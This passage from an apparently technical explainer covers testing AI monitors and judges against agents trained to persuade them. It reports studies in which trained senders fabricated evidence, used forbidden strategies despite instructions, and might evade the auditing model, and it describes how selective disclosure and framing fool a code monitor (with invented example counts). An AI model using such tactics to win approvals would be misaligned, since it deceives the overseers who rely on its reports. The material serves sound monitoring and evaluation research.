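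A false report can also share nearly all its information with an honest one. In Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review data, faithful reviews scored 0.901 on average, reviews with altered experimental results 0.893 and low-effort reviews 0.894. The real human reviews scored only 0.818. A review that describes the right method but misstates the results is still obviously about the same paper. The ordinary judge that could see the paper distinguished them better here, scoring faithful reviews 0.698 and those with altered results 0.565. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their score measures shared information, not correctness. They did not test agents that pad their reports with details from the source to increase the overlap, as a coding agent could by listing every function it had changed.

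### Replacing the second reviewer with repeated runs

An operator with only one reviewer can run it several times on the same change. However, the information two runs share can differ from the information each gives about the task. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows this with a fair coin toss as the task. If each run reports the result correctly 90% of the time, a single report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Two runs agree 82% of the time and share only 0.32 bits. A score based on the information the runs share would therefore undervalue the reviewer.

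Robertson proposes this payment instead:

1. Run the reviewer twice on one randomly chosen task. A critic decides whether the two answers count as the same.
2. If they differ, pay −1 and stop.
3. If they match, run the reviewer on other random tasks until one of its answers matches the first. Pay the number of these extra runs, minus 1.

In the coin example, the first two answers match 82% of the time, and the search then takes two runs on average. The average payment is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 1 = 0.64, while a reviewer that guesses gets 0. Robertson proves that the average payment equals another measure of information, Pearson's, between the task and the critic's classification of the answer. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the critic ignores only differences that reveal nothing about the task.

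The procedure takes 3.64 runs on average in this example, but the number of runs has no upper limit. A reviewer that knew how far the search had progressed could earn more by withholding the matching answer. Starting each run with an empty memory and not telling the reviewer its place in the search should prevent this. Aznag and colleagues describe the same weakness in a similar payment for two reviewers, which needs at most three cases on average.

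In this method, "information about the task" means anything that distinguishes one task from another. A reviewer earns 1 on average whether it labels every change correctly, always misses the same 200 faults, or labels changes by their length.

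## Testing a judge against a sender trained to persuade it

An operator needs changes of known quality to find out which of these a reviewer is doing. The operator can also use them to measure how well the monitor performs against an agent that has learned what persuades it. A test with fixed messages can't measure this. The framing studies above mostly used notes written in advance, and the MixTalk senders were not trained against their judges.

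### Running the monitor four times

The operator first collects changes whose quality it has established without the monitor's help, for instance with hidden tests or a long record in production. It sets some aside for training a sender and keeps the rest for the test, with about the same share of sound changes as the monitor will meet in use. It then runs the monitor on the test changes under four conditions:

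- **Alone.** The monitor sees the code and nothing that the agent wrote or selected.
- **Full disclosure.** The monitor also sees every test result the agent has, without commentary.
- **Ordinary sender.** The agent adds its usual notes, having had no training against this monitor.
- **Optimised sender.** The operator first trains the agent on the other set of changes, with this monitor's approvals as the reward, and then freezes it.

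The counts below are invented. As before, 300 of the 1,000 changes are sound, the sender's advantage is wrong approvals minus wrong refusals, and the judge's loss is the sum of the two.

| Condition | Sound changes approved | Unsound changes approved | Sender's advantage | Correct decisions | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 210 | 140 | 50 | 770 | 230 |
| Full disclosure | 285 | 35 | 20 | 950 | 50 |
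| Ordinary sender | 270 | 110 | 80 | 860 | 140 |
| Optimised sender | 285 | 395 | 380 | 590 | 410 |

An operator who tested only the ordinary sender would conclude that reading the agent's notes helps the monitor make 90 more correct decisions. With the optimised sender, reading them leads to 180 fewer, so this monitor would do better not to read them. With full disclosure, the monitor makes only 50 mistakes. The other 360 mistakes it makes with the optimised sender come from what the agent chose to show and how the agent described it. The operator could probably prevent many of these by logging the tests itself.

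The monitor is also reasoning badly. Only 285 of the 680 changes it approves are sound, while a correct Bayesian's approvals would be right at least half the time. The monitor may have the wrong prior, or it may assume that the agent still writes its notes as it did before training. To find out which, the operator can show the monitor some of the trained agent's past notes, along with the true quality of the changes they describe, and repeat the test. If the monitor then approves far fewer unsound changes, it had mainly misunderstood the agent's policy.

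The measured advantage is a lower limit, because another training method might find a better strategy. An operator should therefore train several senders and plan for the most successful one. The test set also has to be fairly large. The standard error on the 395 wrong approvals is about 13 with 700 unsound changes, but it would be about 42 if the test used only 70 and the count were scaled up to 700.

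A monitor could pass this test by ignoring every message, so the operator should also try a sender that argues for the right answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested both kinds of sender on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 55.9% correctly on its own. After three rounds of persuasion, its accuracy fell to 27.3% when the arguments favoured a wrong answer and rose to 93.5% when they favoured the right one. These figures imply that listening improves GPT-4o's accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of the senders it meets are misleading. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same calculation works for any judge.

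Sometimes nobody knows the right answers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. The researchers gave AI judges arguments for both sides from stronger and weaker advocates, and measured how much the decision depended on who was arguing. A judge should respond to good arguments, but it shouldn't decide a case according to which side has the better advocate. This method can show that a judge depends too heavily on the advocates, but it can't measure the judge's loss.

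### Training a prosecutor

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained senders against a fixed AI judge. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. In each of 1,221 games, the sender played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. It wrote three messages, and the judge gave a probability of guilt after each one. The judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The instructions set its starting probability of guilt at 50%, or at 10% in a "stubborn" version.

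The sender's reward was the judge's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, regardless of whether the defendant was guilty. Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn judge's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 when the sender was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 when it was Qwen3-8B. A judge that started at 10% therefore ended at about 96% on average, in 100 trials held out from training.

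The senders also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the evidence list, and the trials in the collection date from 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

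The sender was told, "Be honest about what you present." The judge was told that the sender might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was true, and the judge had no list to check against. The judge therefore treated cheap talk as verifiable evidence. A judge with the list could have rejected the video immediately, so the results apply mainly to judges that cannot check the evidence.

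By the end of training, the 4B sender fabricated evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn judge, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. This differs from the earlier models, where a stricter judge gets better evidence because the sender can't fabricate it.

After training, the models also made substantially more fabricated claims on tasks they hadn't been trained on, in which they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. For Qwen3-8B, the number more than doubled.

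Wei and colleagues then analyzed 8,800 games to find which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, telling the judge what to believe and inventing facts had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so a sender could earn the reward honestly, but the reward did not favor honest strategies over dishonest ones.

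The study doesn't measure the judge's loss, because it scores how far the judge's beliefs shift, not whether its verdicts are correct. It also lacks a run in which the judge reads the complete evidence list. Some of these defendants were presumably guilty, and in their cases a judge with all the evidence would also have raised its belief in guilt well above 10%.

### Whether the sender knows it is inventing evidence

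A sender that fabricates a claim may know that the claim has no support, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or it may mistake the claim for part of the record, which they call hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the senders whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, while the sender was still playing the prosecutor.

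They found evidence of both but did not estimate the share of each. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones, but models with more training were worse at recognising any given set. All the models made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign of hallucination under pressure, although a model still playing the prosecutor might also be lying about its earlier claim.

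The judge's loss is the same either way. But the difference matters to an operator that plans to ask the agent whether its evidence is real, because an agent that has lost track of the record can give a wrong answer without intending to deceive.

### Safeguards on the sender's side

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the sender which strategies it could and couldn't use. Before training, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model. Showing the models 614 examples of clean persuasion beforehand reduced them further. But the models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies as training for belief shift went on. In some cases they used a strategy after correctly identifying it as forbidden in their written reasoning.

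Teaching the senders to recognise fabrications didn't help much either. They became nearly perfect at recognising them, but used almost as many misaligned strategies as senders that hadn't been taught to.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that an AI auditor found in a game, and trained for 200 steps. These were the changes:

| Training with the penalty | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
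|---|---|---|
| Misaligned strategies, with written guidance | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Belief shift, with written guidance | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Misaligned strategies, with guidance and examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Belief shift, with guidance and examples from GPT-5.4-mini | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Without penalties, the belief shift had risen by 76% and 132%, so the senders lost some of their influence by being more honest. Penalties reduced coercive language more than they reduced distortions of fact. Reducing coercive language helps a judge less, because an operator can tell a monitor to ignore commands, but a false test result may look just like a true one.

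All these safeguards also require control over how the agent learns. An operator that buys its coding agent from another company doesn't have that control, so it must rely on checking the agent's claims.

### Stronger senders and weaker judges

Cheng and You, whose trained senders appeared earlier, also compared different senders and judges. The sender argued for a controversial claim, and the judge placed itself on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The gain is the number of points by which the judge moved towards the sender's position. These are the average gains after three rounds:

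| Sender | Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | Judge: Mistral-7B | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

The small sender trained only against the Llama judge but also improved against the other two, so it learned more than how to exploit one model's weakness. It nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 against Mistral but still fell far short of it against Llama. A weak sender may be enough to reveal the problem in an easily persuaded judge, but it can make a more resistant judge look much safer than it is.

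The number of rounds can also change which judge moves more. After a single message from DeepSeek-R1, the Llama judge had moved 0.23 points and the Qwen judge 0.71, but after three rounds Llama had moved further than Qwen. An operator that lets an agent reply to refusals should therefore test the monitor with replies, since a ranking based on single messages may not hold.

Larger senders generally gained more against the Llama judge. Over three rounds, GPT-4o gained 0.62 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04. Gains also tended to be larger when the judge already had medium or high confidence in the claim. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory partly predicts this, since a small push changes a decision only if the judge is already near its threshold.

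These were matters of opinion, so there was no correct answer from which to calculate the judge's loss. The Mistral judge also moved by more than a point for every sender, even the untrained small one. It may have tended to agree with whatever it read. To find out, a tester could add a run with an irrelevant message and subtract any movement it causes.

### Searching over prompts

Training a model's weights isn't the only way to optimise a sender. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, searched for good instructions instead, which also works with models whose weights are not public. One of their games is Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, except that the prosecutor writes its case in ordinary language. The search works as follows:

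1. Each side starts with one instruction, for example about the tone of a message or how much detail to include.
2. The two models play the game with each combination of instructions, and software records the average payoffs.
3. The software calculates how often each side should use each instruction, given what the other side is doing.
4. A language model proposes a new instruction for each side that does better against the other's current mix.
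5. The process repeats until neither side finds an improvement.

The judge's prompt includes the instructions that shape the sender's messages, as a substitute for commitment. The sender loses points if the judge would do better by not following the sender's recommendation, and this penalty replaces the obedience constraint.

The search found the pattern that Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts, in which the sender always tells the truth about the guilty and sometimes lies about the innocent. In a simplified version, where software turned each message into a recommendation for or against, the most that either side could still gain by changing its strategy fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of search. If this is on the same scale as the courtroom payoffs, it corresponds to up to 100 decisions in 1,000, so the search came near the equilibrium but did not reach it.

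Removing the obedience penalty changed how often the sender lied, but hiding its instructions from the judge made little difference. The second result is surprising because, without commitment, the sender's messages should become worthless. Li and colleagues suggest that the sender was protecting its reputation over repeated games. The judge may also have believed messages without good reason, as AI judges have done in other experiments.

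Safety training can complicate the test. The researchers' sender was poor at concealing information at first, so they had another model assess its drafts and prompt it to obscure more, but this made little difference. A Llama model without safety training was not a better sender, since it sometimes failed to describe guilty defendants as guilty, which only lost it convictions. Testers therefore can't assume that the least restrained model will be the most persuasive.

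In a version with several stages, the judge remembered earlier messages. The sender began honestly, found that it gained by lying, and then lied less after the judge started ignoring it. A test with a single round would miss both the lies and the judge's response. However, the method needs a great many model calls. It also mostly varies writing style, so it may miss strategies that depend on choosing particular evidence.

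### Comparing AI judges with Bayes's rule and with people

The upper limits in the earlier sections assume a judge that updates by Bayes's rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested this assumption with the Old Bailey trials that Wei and colleagues later used. Where pieces of evidence were roughly independent, they estimated the correct posterior and compared it with the AI judge's reported posterior. Large models' answers correlated moderately with the estimates, and small models' answers correlated less. The estimates relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, so the judges' errors don't account for all of the gap.

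They also presented the same evidence in different orders over three rounds. All the judges convicted more often when the evidence for guilt came first, even with instructions to follow Bayes's rule. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials that began with the strongest evidence for guilt and 22% of those that began with the weakest. A perfect Bayesian would also show a gap then, because the two orders would have given it different evidence. Only a gap that remains after the last round is a mistake. An operator can test for such a gap by running each case in both orders and comparing the final decisions.

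One of the models they use for human errors, Grether's, is also useful for describing a faulty judge. It changes Bayes's rule to

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the message is if the change is sound. A correct judge has α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the judge neglects the prior, and if β is above 1, it overreacts to evidence.

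Such an error changes how many approvals the agent gets from the coding monitor. The agent puts its note on every sound change and on a fraction q of the unsound ones, so the strength of the evidence is 1/q. The monitor approves as long as q is no more than 3/7 raised to the power α/β. With correct updating, the agent gets 600 approvals. If α is 0.5, it gets 758 approvals and the monitor makes only 542 correct decisions. If β is 0.5, so that the monitor underreacts to the evidence, the agent gets 429 approvals and the monitor makes 871 correct decisions. The underreacting monitor does better than one that updates correctly because it acts like a monitor with a higher threshold, and it shares that monitor's weakness if the agent can't produce strong evidence.

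A judge can follow Bayes's rule and still be easy to mislead if its likelihoods make it far too certain. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' posteriors with those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods, and found that they matched fairly closely. But it also found that 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the models treated the evidence as impossible under the alternative.

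People and AI judges can't substitute for each other in such tests. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from an online forum where people say whether a reply changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had and the other hadn't. Eight models, each playing the original poster, got between 41% and 46% of these judgements wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. People responded more to new content and confident language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A reply that changed somebody's mind was not necessarily correct, so disagreeing with people does not make a model a bad judge. But an operator can't assume that a message that fails to persuade its staff will also fail to persuade its monitor.

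### Where these tests can mislead

Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the judge, as the auditor that counted misaligned strategies, and as the source of the penalty. A sender trained to avoid the penalty may learn to use fewer such strategies or to use them in ways this auditor doesn't notice, and the count would fall either way. The trade-off between honesty and persuasion looked similar with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, so the results are less likely to depend on one judge, but this doesn't address the problem with the auditor.

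Human annotators checked 30 games and agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts. However, they could already see those verdicts, which may have influenced them in the way that visible answers influence AI judges. The penalised models in the sample had also been trained for only 100 steps, not the full 200. A safer test would score the sender with something it never trained against, such as hidden tests, or people who record their own verdict first. A second AI model would only partly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so two models may well miss the same errors.

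The senders in these training studies were also small. Cheng and You trained a model with 3 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion. Companies deploy much stronger agents, and a developer that rewards approvals may train them for far longer than 100 steps. An operator that can't train a sender that strong could still test several model sizes and lengths of training. If the sender's advantage is still growing at the largest size or the last step, the operator should expect a deployed agent to do better than the test sender.

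A good result also goes out of date. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Operators should therefore repeat the test whenever they change the agent or the monitor, and use new cases if the old ones might have been included in training data.

The test also produces a model that is good at deceiving the operator's own monitor. The operator shouldn't reuse the test sender for ordinary work, even on a different kind of task, because Wei and colleagues' senders also fabricated more in tasks they had never trained on. The operator should also restrict access to the sender's messages, because another agent could copy the ones that worked.
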